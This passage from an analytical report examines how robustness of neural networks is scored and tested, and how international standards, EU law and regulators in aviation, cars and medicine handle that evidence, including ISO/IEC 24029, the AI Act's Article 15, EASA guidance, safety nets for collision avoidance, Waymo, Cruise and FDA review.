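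Researchers face the same choice when they average ordinary and robust accuracy. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports a training method with 82.1% ordinary and 50.7% robust accuracy. A variant trained with stronger attacks had 77.6% and 50.9%. The variant has the lower average, 64.2 against 66.4, and most users would agree with that ranking, but someone who expected an attack on every input would prefer the variant for its slightly higher robust accuracy.

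### What an average hides

Each entry in the table of scores is itself an average. System A's 84% at new sites could mean 84% at every site, or 92% at nine sites and 12% at the tenth, where patients would be in serious danger.

A robustness score averaged over categories can hide poor performance in one of them. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) notes that adversarial training often widens the differences in error rate between categories. A detector could become more robust on average while getting worse at recognising cyclists.

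### What can be said for single scores

Single scores have nevertheless been useful in research. Developers' own tests had ranked some fragile networks above more robust ones, and scoring them all on the same measure of robust accuracy reversed the order. Tamponi and colleagues also value shared benchmarks because outsiders can use them to compare systems under the same controlled changes. They think these benchmarks can help establish initial trust before a system goes into use.

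Buyers can read a single score, but many would struggle with a table of fifteen corruptions and three norms. Car buyers already rely on a single score from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, which condenses many tests, including some of passenger and pedestrian protection, into a rating of up to five stars.

The exact weight given to each quality may also matter less than the three-system example suggests. When Hesse and colleagues doubled the weight of one group of qualities at a time, the five best networks stayed much the same, except when the extra weight went to equal performance across categories.

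These points support a single score for a group of similar uses. Most family cars face roughly the same kinds of crash, so one set of weights suits most buyers. Image classifiers have much more varied uses, and doubling a weight is a small change compared with the difference between a border agency, which must withstand attacks, and a hospital that can ignore them. The five networks with the best QUBA scores kept 21% to 28% of their accuracy under attack, while the adversarially trained networks kept 52% on average. A border agency that bought from the top of the list would therefore get a system poorly suited to its purpose. Hesse and colleagues stress that "no single model is universally superior" and let users change the weights.

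### Profiles, minimums and weighting by harm

A profile reports every result separately. Bunzel publishes ordinary and robust accuracy side by side, arguing that any combination of them hides information. The hospitals could then ignore the attack column and choose C. But buyers have to know which columns matter, and a seller can advertise the most flattering one.

A minimum score for each condition gives a clear pass or fail. If the hospitals require 85% under noise and 85% at new sites, only C passes. Euro NCAP builds minimums into its stars, so excellent passenger protection cannot make up for poor pedestrian protection. But A fails the hospitals' test by one point at new sites, which could be due to chance in the choice of test images. The more conditions there are, the more likely a good system is to fail one by chance. Minimums also can't rank the systems that pass.

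A minimum score suits attacks better than weather, because an attacker can choose the condition. Tramèr and Boneh consider average accuracy over attacks less suitable for security than union accuracy, which is accuracy against an attacker who picks the most damaging change for each input. *S2O* (2026) points out that union accuracy can never exceed the lowest accuracy against any single attack. Union accuracy can still overstate robustness if attackers can mix types of change. One of Tramèr and Boneh's networks had a union accuracy of 65.7% against tiny pixel changes and small rotations, but its accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker could mix the two in one image.

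The third option is to weight each error by the harm it does:

expected harm = sum over conditions of (number of inputs × error rate × harm per error)

Suppose that of every 1,000 inputs, 890 have sensor noise, 100 come from a new site and 10 come from an attacker. An ordinary error does 1 unit of harm, and an error that an attacker causes does h units. From the error rates of the three systems, the totals are:

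- A: 890 × 0.08 + 100 × 0.16 + 10 × 0.90 × h = 87.2 + 9h
- B: 890 × 0.20 + 100 × 0.25 + 10 × 0.40 × h = 203 + 4h
- C: 890 × 0.12 + 100 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.95 × h = 116.8 + 9.5h

A is the best choice if h is below about 23, and B is the best if h is higher. This method comes closest to measuring what a regulator cares about, and a rare but terrible failure can decide the result. But it requires numbers that are hard to find. Somebody has to judge whether a successful attack is 10 or 50 times as bad as an ordinary mistake. The number of attacks is even harder to estimate, because attackers who learn that 90% of their attempts succeed against A will probably try more often.

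The three methods work best together. A standard could require the full profile from every developer, and the authority responsible for each use could set minimums for the conditions that matter for that use. Buyers could then rank the passing systems by expected harm, or by any score whose weights they choose.

### When the score becomes a target

Once buyers or regulators rely on a published score, developers have a reason to raise it in the easiest way. Suppose the maker of system C wants it to rank first under equal weights. Adversarial training raises C's attack score from 5 to 58 but lowers its noise and new-site scores by 10 points each. C's overall average rises from 61 to 72, just above B's, which puts it in first place. But the hospitals bought C for its performance under noise and at new sites, and its average for those two conditions falls from 89 to 79.

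A score can also mislead when nobody intends to deceive. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on the MNIST digits against three kinds of attack at once, using programs that follow the gradient. The network learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. This protected it against tiny changes to every pixel, but it also removed the gradient that the programs needed to find larger changes to a few pixels. The network seemed to resist all three kinds of attack until the researchers used programs that work without the gradient, which cut its accuracy to 52%. Another network, trained only against tiny changes, had better training scores on the other two kinds of attack than networks that had really learned to resist them, so choosing by that score would have meant picking the wrong network.

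To guard against this problem, Yin and colleagues removed brightness and contrast changes from AutoAugment before training, because the test contains both. The gains on those corruptions therefore did not come from training on them. They also expect that testers will have to change robustness benchmarks as networks improve. Tamponi and colleagues warn that benchmarks can become obsolete within months.

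A profile reveals some of this behaviour, since the hospitals would see C's scores drop in the columns they care about. Minimum scores would prevent the trade-off, because the new C would fall below the hospitals' minimum of 85%. But minimums give developers no reason to improve a result that already passes, so scores may end up just above them. A testing body that introduces new images and attacks can keep results comparable by running a few older systems through each new version of the test.

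## What international standards and EU law ask of a robustness test

A minimum score binds developers only if an authority sets it. International standards bodies and the European Union have begun to write rules for robustness tests, but none of the rules they have published so far sets a minimum score.

The main international work on the robustness of neural networks is the ISO/IEC 24029 series. Part 1 is an overview, Part 2 covers mathematical proofs, and Part 3, still a draft, covers statistical tests. In ISO and IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility, so a company that claims to comply has promised only what the "shall" sentences require. Using the series is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it.

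### Part 1: an overview without requirements

Part 1 is the 2021 report with the six-step procedure, which lets testers change the metric after a failure. As a technical report, it contains no requirements. CEN, one of Europe's standards bodies, approved ISO/IEC's text as a European technical report in December 2023, but following it remained optional.

ISO/IEC sorts the available methods into three families. Statistical methods measure how much performance changes on a set of test data. Formal methods prove that a property holds for a range of inputs. Empirical methods rely on field trials, benchmarks and expert judgement, so two teams may reach different results. Each method supplies only "partial indicators" of robustness that an evaluator has to combine, and Part 1 gives no rule for combining them.

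Part 1's example of a well-defined goal shows how little a general document can specify. ISO/IEC first rejects as too vague the requirement that a network be robust to inputs unlike its training data. The improved version adds that the inputs belong to the same domain and may be real or hypothetical, and refers the tester to a list of metrics. It still specifies no perturbation, range or tolerance, so a developer could declare almost any result a success.

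The advice on planning is more useful. Before testing, the team writes a protocol that explains why the test is needed, how it is designed, how the results will be analysed and how records will be kept. ISO/IEC modelled this protocol on the plans researchers write before clinical investigations. A dated protocol would show whether a company changed its metric after seeing the results.

### Part 2: proofs

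Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) is a full international standard. In the method it describes, engineers model the system mathematically, write the requirement as a mathematical statement, and run a tool that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

The developer has to define the domain of use by clear attributes. ISO/IEC's example is a face-capture system. Each face must measure at least 40 by 40 pixels, more than 70% of it should normally be visible, and performance gets worse outside a certain range of camera angles. An outsider can check a photograph against limits like these, but not against a phrase such as "normal conditions".

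A developer can then ask a closed question, such as whether the output varies by less than a threshold, or an open one, such as how large the region is in which the output stays the same. The open question suits a regulator that has not yet chosen a pass mark, because the answer is a number the regulator can compare with any mark it sets later.

Part 2 defines sensitivity, a central term, as the extent to which a network's output varies when its inputs change. A note then contradicts this definition by mistakenly describing a more sensitive network as less likely to change its outputs when the input changes carry information. The note was correct in the 2022 draft.

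The parts also define stability differently. Part 2 treats it as a matter of degree, while the draft of Part 3 defines it as the ability to produce an unchanging output. A network that changes its label for 1 rotated image in 1,000 is very stable by the first definition and arguably not stable at all by the second. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, uses a third definition, which allows the output to change only in a controlled way. A buyer who reads that a network is "stable" therefore needs to know which definition the seller used.

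### Part 3: statistical tests

The draft of Part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2025), dated 8 December 2025, comes closest to a common test. Its requirements start when developers specify a system and continue while it is in use. If a network keeps learning after release, for example, its developer has to test each updated version on both the new data and the old, to make sure that a pedestrian detector that adapts to winter streets still works in summer.

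The draft describes five ways to assess robustness:

- measuring the performance drop between normal and changed conditions
- counting how often the system fails when testers apply a particular perturbation
- estimating the probability that a network violates a stated property
- estimating the smallest change that alters a network's decision
- measuring the curvature of a network's outputs, on the theory that simpler outputs indicate a more robust network

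For the first three methods, the developer must set a threshold before the test, based on the task, the use, existing knowledge and good practice. ISO/IEC supplies no threshold values, and a developer with a new kind of product may find no established practice. ISO/IEC recommends the last two methods only for comparing networks with each other.

Under the second method, a system counts as robust if its measured failure rate is below the threshold, however small the test. Suppose the threshold is 1% and a detector really fails on 2% of images. In a test of 50 images, it has a 36% chance of making no mistakes and so passing. Its chance of passing falls to 13% with 100 images and about 0.5% with 1,000. A company with a poor product is therefore more likely to pass if it tests on fewer images. Requiring the 95% upper bound on the failure rate to be below the threshold would remove this advantage,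 because by the 3/n rule even a perfect result would need about 300 images. Part 1 mentions using an appropriate statistical test for the decision, but the draft's rule for this method does not include one.

The guidance on deliberate attacks is weaker still. It consists of two sentences, and both use "can" rather than "shall". Testers can measure how often the network makes errors under a fixed maximum perturbation, and can create the perturbations with methods such as the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. The fast gradient sign method changes every input value once in the direction that raises the error, and projected gradient descent does this repeatedly in smaller steps. Both methods rely on the gradient, and the draft does not mention adaptive attacks, so a developer could follow the guidance completely and still publish a robust accuracy that is far too high.

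ISO/IEC may still correct these faults. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, and ISO/IEC still lists the document as under development.

| Document | Terms | Procedure | Test material | Metric | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 (2021) | Defined | Six steps, all optional | Left to the developer | A list to choose from | Left to the developer |
| Part 2 (2023) | Defined, with a slip | Partly required | Left to the developer | Proof, counterexample or inconclusive | Left to the developer |
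| Part 3 (draft, 2025) | Mostly from other standards | Largely required | Must be representative, but none supplied | Five kinds of method | Required in advance for three methods, but no values |

The series mainly standardises terms and procedure. As with Part 1, two companies can follow Part 3 and still publish results that are not comparable.

### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to be robust. A system can count as high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is on a list that includes biometric identification and critical infrastructure.

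Article 15 requires these systems to reach an "appropriate" level of robustness and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Developers may achieve this with backup systems or plans for a safe shutdown. If a system continues to learn, developers must prevent its biased outputs from distorting later training. Where appropriate, they must also protect against deliberate attacks, including adversarial examples.

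The Act does not define robustness or specify how much is appropriate. Under Article 15, the Commission is to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement. Article 9 requires developers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set in advance to suit the system's purpose. The Act and the draft of Part 3 therefore have the same gap, since both require a pass mark but let the developer choose it.

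Article 15 also does not apply directly to every safety-critical use. Cars and aircraft come under their own rules, which EU lawmakers have to bring into line with the Act's requirements. Developers of medical software, however, have to comply with Article 15 directly.

### How a standard acquires legal force

Harmonised standards are meant to turn words such as "appropriate" into something engineers can check. The Commission requests a standard, the European bodies CEN and CENELEC write it, and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it is satisfactory. A product that meets the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence to the contrary.

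Companies may show compliance without using a harmonised standard, but they then have to persuade the authorities that their own method is good enough. A harmonised standard for robustness would therefore have much more influence than the ISO/IEC series has today. The European committee for AI standards, JTC 21, collaborated on Part 2 of that series, but this does not by itself create a presumption of conformity.

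The presumption also makes any gap in a standard more serious. If a robustness standard let developers choose their own pass marks without strict conditions, a company with a lenient mark could claim the same legal benefit as one with a demanding one.

### Missed deadlines and postponed duties

The standards have missed two deadlines, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026. One of these was to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts.

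| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | After the first deadline passes, the Commission extends it to August 2025, which CEN and CENELEC also miss |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC set a new target of the fourth quarter of 2026 |
| July 2026 | An amending law postpones the duties for high-risk systems |
| August 2026 | Robustness becomes a separate standards project |
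| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses on the Act's list |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in regulated products |

The European Union's amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation 2026/1744, 2026), delays the duties for listed uses by 16 months and those for regulated products by a year. The lack of standards and the slow appointment of national authorities are among the reasons it gives.

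The Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament, 2026) records a vote by Parliament on 16 June 2026 and a decision by the Council on 29 June, and is dated 8 July. Parliament's research service gives 29 May as the adoption date, but the regulation is the better authority. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman.

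If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a model before the duties begin, it may keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation's explanation of this exemption does not mention retraining. A manufacturer could therefore argue that a retrained network has the same design, even though Le and Cao found that certified robustness can differ greatly after retraining.

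The first harmonised standard under the Act concerns quality management, the way a company organises its work, so testers cannot use it to determine how many pedestrians a detector may miss. The research service dates its publication to October 2026, but Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, had already listed it as published in July. The two dates may refer to different steps, since a standard has to exist before the Official Journal can cite it.

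Work on robustness began before it received its new project number. An earlier plan, which Portail Qualité also described, put accuracy and robustness together in the second part of a standard called prEN 18229. That combined draft reached public consultation, and the Serbian standards body, ISS (2025), closed its comment period on 6 January 2026. By July the second part covered transparency instead.

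Accuracy is now covered in Part 4 and robustness in Part 5. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the robustness project, two days after the Act's duties for listed high-risk uses were originally due to begin. Material from the combined draft may speed up the work, but developers still have no harmonised standard for robustness.

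### Spain's interim guide

AESIA wrote its guide to robustness for this interval. The guide came out of a Spanish programme in which companies tried out the Act's requirements with help from regulators and outside experts. It is not legally binding, and AESIA plans to revise it as the standards develop. The December 2025 version still refers readers to the combined draft on accuracy and robustness, so it is already partly out of date.

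AESIA emphasises that a system must be able to stop safely when its developer cannot guarantee adequate robustness. Its test of a system that looks for false reports to the police uses a program to randomly replace 5% of the words in each report. The reason, according to the risk analysis, is that small differences in wording could put a report in the wrong category. The worst error is to label a true report as false, because the police might then fail to deal with it properly.

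The developer takes equal numbers of reports labelled true and false from the data reserved for checking the system. In a 200-word report, the program replaces 10 words with others from a broad list of Spanish words. AESIA describes this as a local test because the new versions stay close to the originals.

The example is valuable because it derives a test from a particular harm, but it has three problems as a template for other developers. First, replacing words at random can change the facts. If the program replaces "not" or "knife", the report may no longer describe the same event, and the system might be right to respond differently. A person would have to check the new versions, or the program would have to use only synonyms.

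Random replacement also says little about deliberate deception, because somebody who wants a false report to pass would choose the words carefully.

An overall failure rate would hide the error that AESIA fears most. Suppose the developer makes 10 versions each of 100 true and 100 false reports, and the system changes its answer on 60 of the 2,000, a failure rate of 3%. If all 60 are versions of true reports that the system now labels false, the failure rate for true reports is 6%. The developer should set a separate limit for that error. The 10 versions of one report are also far from independent, so when the 3/n rule is applied to true reports, n is closer to 100 than 1,000.

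AESIA acknowledges that a local result does not extend to other reports, and suggests making the local tests as extensive as possible.

### General standards or standards for each field

Spain's example of replacing Spanish words would not apply to a test of a pedestrian detector, so it could not have come from a document that covers every kind of AI. European experts disagree about how much of this detail belongs in standards.

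The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's scientific service, favours a few general standards that set the main requirements for all high-risk systems, with extra rules for particular sectors or technologies where the general ones do not suffice. It accepts that a general standard may not be able to fix one way of measuring robustness, and wants it to give developers clear criteria for choosing their tests and measures. The current European drafts follow this approach. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, for instance, describes the part on accuracy as "not specific to any particular sector".

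General standards have practical advantages. They cover products that belong to no established industry, and a company that sells to both hospitals and factories can use one procedure. They also need fewer committees. CEN and CENELEC have not finished a general standard on robustness since the Commission's request in 2023, so writing a dozen for separate sectors could take much longer.

Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards leave developers with too much to interpret. The Commission's own request, they point out, calls for a range of technical options that developers can choose from according to a system's purpose, and the planned standards do not yet provide enough detail for this. They propose three layers:

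- General standards would fix common principles and terms.
- Standards for particular fields would identify the risks at each stage of a system's life and recommend suitable practices.
- A public collection of methods would grow as developers proposed new tests and reported what they had learned.

The ISO/IEC series supports their diagnosis. It has three general documents, but developers still have to find their own test material and set their own pass marks. These are the hardest parts of a test to standardise for all uses at once. For a single use, such as reading scans for tumours, a committee of radiologists and engineers could at least agree on a set of test scans and a maximum miss rate.

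The third layer is harder to defend. Tamponi and colleagues want it to keep pace with research, which a standard cannot do if it takes years to revise. But a presumption of conformity needs a fixed text, so that a company and a regulator can agree on what the company had to do. A collection that changes every month could offer advice but not that presumption. Somebody would also have to vet the tests, because developers have an interest in proposing ones that their products pass.

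The two positions overlap, since the JRC allows for additions by sector and Tamponi and colleagues keep a general layer. They differ mainly on whether sector standards are an occasional supplement or a necessary part of the system. For robustness, the view that they are necessary is more convincing. A general standard can require a dated goal, a record of every attempt and a minimum level of statistical confidence, but it cannot set limits specific to one field, such as how many pedestrians a detector may miss, and still be useful in others, such as hospitals.

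Lawmakers have already combined the approaches for machinery. The 2026 amendments moved industrial machines out of the Act's direct requirements and into what the EU calls a "sectoral approach". The Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the machinery sector has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on the general ones for a presumption of conformity. This answers the objection about delay, as long as the general standard is ready, because a sector can start with that standard and replace parts of it later.

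### Who writes the standards

Setting a pass mark means judging how much harm is acceptable, so it matters who sets it. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked for AI standards to be set more openly.

The complainant had commissioned a paper from an outside lawyer arguing that standard-setting must respect the rule of law, including transparency and the public's right to take part. According to the European Ombudsman, the complainant sent it to the Commission on 12 May 2025 and on the same day asked for the affiliations of the experts in JTC 21, and for the agendas and minutes of its Working Group 2. The Commission's services replied on 28 August. DIN lists a different group, Working Group 4, as responsible for robustness, but the request for affiliations covered the whole committee.

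Publishing committee members' affiliations would show whether the people who write a test work for companies that will have to pass it. Industry experts often know the technology best, so excluding them would be a mistake, but outsiders can judge a lenient rule better if they know who proposed it. Publishing the minutes would show whether the committee considered a stricter rule and why it rejected it. The main argument against publishing minutes is that experts may speak less freely, and companies may send fewer experts, if competitors can read the discussion.

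Openness can also conflict with speed. The small group that CEN and CENELEC planned in October 2025 was to consist of experts already active in the work. This saves time but leaves little room for newcomers such as patients' groups or road-safety campaigners. Publishing the group's drafts and its reasons for each threshold would let newcomers object before a standard gains legal force. ISO currently sells the draft of Part 3 for 67 Swiss francs.

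## How aviation, cars and medicine use robustness evidence

Europe still has no harmonised standard for robustness, but taxi companies and hospitals already use neural networks, and aircraft makers want to. Each sector decides in its own way whether a system may enter service. In all three, a robustness result is one piece of evidence among many. Companies in aviation and road transport increasingly present all this evidence in an assurance case.

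### How a test result fits into an assurance case

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), a paper about an AI model of British airspace, describes the usual building blocks of an assurance case. The table applies them to a hypothetical driverless shuttle bus.

| Building block | Shuttle bus |
|---|---|
| Goal claim | The bus is safe enough to carry passengers without a driver |
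| Context | A fixed route through a town at up to 30 km/h, in daylight and without snow |
| Strategy | Argue separately about seeing pedestrians, braking and handling breakdowns |
| Supporting claim and evidence | The detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000 in fog, because it missed none in 3,000 independent tests |
| Assumption | Artificial fog affects the detector as real fog does |
| Justification | Engineers compared the two on a smaller set of real foggy images |

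The robustness test supports only the fourth row. The company also has to show that the brakes work, that the bus stops when the fog gets too thick, and that passengers are safe while it waits. A failed robustness test does not have to end the project. If the detector does badly in low sun, for example, the company can keep the bus in its depot at those hours and narrow the context to match.

Doubts add up in a long argument. If a case depends on ten independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 90%. The company that writes the case also wants approval, so it may overlook a hazard that an outsider would notice. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) recommends that companies keep adding evidence throughout a system's life, not just at launch. This suits neural networks because a company may retrain one many times after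 the first approval.

### Aviation: objectives without pass marks

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, issued the second edition of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. In it, EASA sets objectives for companies seeking approval and describes the evidence it expects to accept. It uses "stability" for the effect of ordinary fluctuations, such as sensor noise, and "robustness" for performance in adverse conditions.

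| Objective | What the company should examine |
|---|---|
| LM-11, stability of the learning algorithm | The effect on training of replaced data, wrong labels or a different random start |
| LM-12, stability of the trained network | The effect of sensor noise on the output, in typical and extreme cases across the domain of use |
| LM-13, robustness of the trained network | Performance in conditions such as snow and fog, on inputs from outside the domain, and on cases designed to upset the network |
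| IMP-09 and IMP-10 | Stability and robustness again, for the version that will run on the aircraft |

LM-11 addresses the variation in certified robustness that Le and Cao found between training runs. Repeating the tests at the end matters because engineers often simplify a network or round its numbers to fit it on an aircraft's computer. However, the evidence suggested for the final version doesn't include adversarial cases, so a company could run adversarial tests before making these changes and never repeat them.

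The company uses its test results in the safety assessment, which examines how a failure would affect the aircraft. EASA warns that if a poor result leads the company to change the data or the training, the old test data may no longer be valid and the company may need a new, independent set. Using a new set makes it harder to pass by retesting on the same images. The robustness objectives do not set a pass mark.

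Robustness is also only part of EASA's framework. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) lists the framework's four building blocks as trustworthiness analysis, AI assurance, human factors and the reduction of remaining safety risks. Robustness testing belongs to AI assurance.

EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal that responds to the EU's AI Act. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on trustworthiness for the aviation areas that the Act names, which it aims to extend to others. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* calls the requirements "technology-independent", so they apply to many kinds of AI. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to write the framework into the rules for each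 area of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA listed its recent work and mentioned only the first proposal.

A third edition of the guidance is also in draft, and EASA (2026) accepted comments on it until 12 August. The draft adds systems that operate with a human at a distance or with no human present. It also adds techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

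### Aviation's unfinished joint standard

Manufacturers also need an agreed way to meet such rules. Since 2019, a joint committee of the American standards body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE has been writing a standard for this, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, reports about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a target date of June 2026. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with publication planned for 31 December.

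The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure would not affect safety. Companies may use the new standard only up to level C, which covers failures that would seriously reduce safety margins but are not likely to kill anyone. The first edition also excludes information security, for which the committee set up a separate group in 2025.

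In a few demonstrations, neural networks have already fitted into conventional procedures at level C. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a network that recognises runway signs, but concludes that ordinary testing is not enough for more critical functions.

### Safety nets for collision avoidance

Collision avoidance is one of those functions, because wrong advice could steer an aircraft towards the one it should avoid. Work on ACAS Xu showed that engineers can prove selected properties of a network that gives such advice, but those properties do not cover all its advice. A safety net handles the remaining errors by storing the right answer wherever the network is wrong.

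The method works because the correct advice already exists in a large table. Engineers limit each input, such as distance or angle, to a set number of values, which gives a grid of possible situations. They train a network to reproduce the table, then run it on every point of the grid. Wherever the network's advice differs from the table's, they save the correct advice in a smaller fallback table. In flight, the system rounds its measurements to the nearest grid point, looks up that point in the fallback table, and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

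Researchers at the German Aerospace Center built safety nets for two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
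| Memory for the fallback table | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

Both systems gave the correct advice at every grid point. A poorer network would need a larger fallback table, and so more memory, but it would still be safe at these points. Each decision took less than a ten-thousandth of a second on a desktop computer, and the aircraft needs only one decision per second.

The guarantee does not cover the rounding. The turning system uses 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft. If they are evenly spaced over the full circle, neighbouring values are 9 degrees apart and the rounded direction can be wrong by up to 4.5 degrees. At the system's maximum range of 56,000 feet, an error of 4.5 degrees shifts the other aircraft's apparent position sideways by about 4,400 feet. An earlier safety net avoided this problem by verifying the network's advice over continuous regions, but only for fixed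 speeds and a single value of the time until the aircraft would be closest. Neither version corrects a faulty sensor, so the system looks up advice for the situation the sensor reports, even if the real one is different.

The saving in memory is also uncertain. The researchers compare their systems with an original table that needs at least 4 GiB, but that table covers far more situations. A plain table storing only the best advice for each grid point, at one byte per point, would take about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents, less than the safety nets they built. They estimate that better storage would shrink the safety net for climbs and descents to about 20 MiB, smaller than the plain table. They also warn that the results do not indicate the size of a full system, in which each part of the turning system would have about 1.2 billion grid points instead of 53,792.

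A camera-based detector cannot use this method, because nobody has a table of the right answer for every possible image.

### Cars: three standards for perception failures

A car's camera can work exactly as its engineers intended and still miss a pedestrian against low sun. ISO 21448 is the standard for such hazards, which arise without any broken part. It sorts driving situations by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. The developer changes the design or restricts its use to reduce the known hazards, and searches for unknown ones by testing and driving. Robustness tests help with both tasks, since tests with artificial fog measure the effect of a known hazard and tests with unfamiliar distortions may reveal a new one.

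Pavlitska and colleagues note that ISO 21448 never explicitly mentions deep neural networks. They find the most complete treatment in ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles that *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) dates to 2024. ISO/PAS 8800 lists poor robustness and poor performance on unfamiliar data as risks, and recommends robustness tests, more varied training data and redundancy. Under UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, companies must produce a safety case and are expected to justify their claims rigorously, including claims about adversarial weaknesses, but they set their own pass marks.

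### How driverless taxis came into service

American law allowed driverless taxis to start operating without a standardised robustness test. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which contain no such test for neural networks. States control access to their roads, and California, for example, does this by issuing permits.

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes the company's internal procedure for judging whether a system is ready. The aim is to avoid unreasonable risk, as in the car industry's main safety standards. Waymo reviews the system against chosen measures, approves it, and then monitors whether its performance on the road still meets them.

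Waymo later developed this procedure into a full safety case. According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), the company identifies hazards and sets criteria for several layers of the system, such as avoiding incidents, completing journeys and following driving rules. It also assesses whether the safety argument is credible and keeps revising the case in light of new evidence. These criteria apply to the car's behaviour, so a weak network can be acceptable if other parts compensate.

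Strong public evidence on crashes came only after the service started. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarise the main comparisons with human drivers.

| Driverless miles | What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 million | Insurance claims | Substantially fewer claims for damage and injury |
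| 7.1 million | Reported crashes | 55% fewer crashes reported to the police, 80% fewer with any reported injury |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims | 88% fewer claims for damage, 92% fewer for injury |
| 56.7 million | Eleven types of crash | Largest reduction for crashes between vehicles at junctions |

To check whether Waymo does well only because its cars are new, the study of 25.3 million miles also compared it with recent cars that have modern driver assistance. The reductions were nearly as large, at 86% and 90%. The 7.1 million miles were less than 3% of the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to show that driverless cars cause no more deaths than human drivers do.

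These results do not show how robust Waymo's networks are. If a camera misses a pedestrian and another sensor detects them, no crash occurs and the miss does not appear in the data. The miles also come from many software versions, so a weakness in the latest one might not show up for some time.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types across all the American companies that report driverless crashes. This doesn't require mileage data, but it can't show whether crashes are becoming less common. Suppose human drivers have 40 crashes at junctions and 60 elsewhere, and driverless cars have 10 and 40 over the same distance. Crashes away from junctions make up 80% of the driverless total and 60% of the human total, even though driverless cars have a third fewer of them.

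Waymo's competitor Cruise had permits for its driverless taxis, but they did not guarantee safety. In October 2023 one of the taxis hit a woman in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about 6 metres as it tried to pull over, because its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month. A test with foggy or noisy photographs would probably not have revealed this fault, because it was in how the car responded after a crash.

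### Medicine: reviewing each device for its purpose

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before they go on sale. In January 2025, it published draft guidance on what companies should submit for AI-enabled devices. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed consultation on FDA draft guidance on artificial intelligence-enabled device software functions*, the draft recommends that companies confirm performance under real-world conditions, keep test data independent of training data, and report results for subgroups of patients. It also recommends testing for adversarial robustness, bias and loss of performance over time. FDA guidance does not bind companies, even once final, but it describes what reviewers expect.

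Test data can count as independent even if they come from the same hospital as the training data, provided they come from different patients. But the pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues studied had an inflated score on new X-rays from its training hospitals, partly because it could identify which hospital an X-ray came from. A reviewer needs separate results for each hospital, including some that supplied no training data, to detect this fault.

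Most AI-enabled medical devices reach the American market by a route called 510(k), in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The regulator therefore doesn't have to set a minimum score, but accuracy can fall over successive products. If reviewers accepted each new product when its accuracy was no more than 1 percentage point below its predecessor's, the tenth new product could be 10 points worse than the original. Testing them all on the same set of scans would reveal such a decline.

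Networks also change after approval. US law allows a company to submit a plan for future changes with its application. In the plan, the company describes the changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of an X-ray network might plan to retrain it each year on scans from new hospitals and release the new version only if it is no less accurate at any of the earlier hospitals. The plan should also include repeating the robustness tests on each new version.

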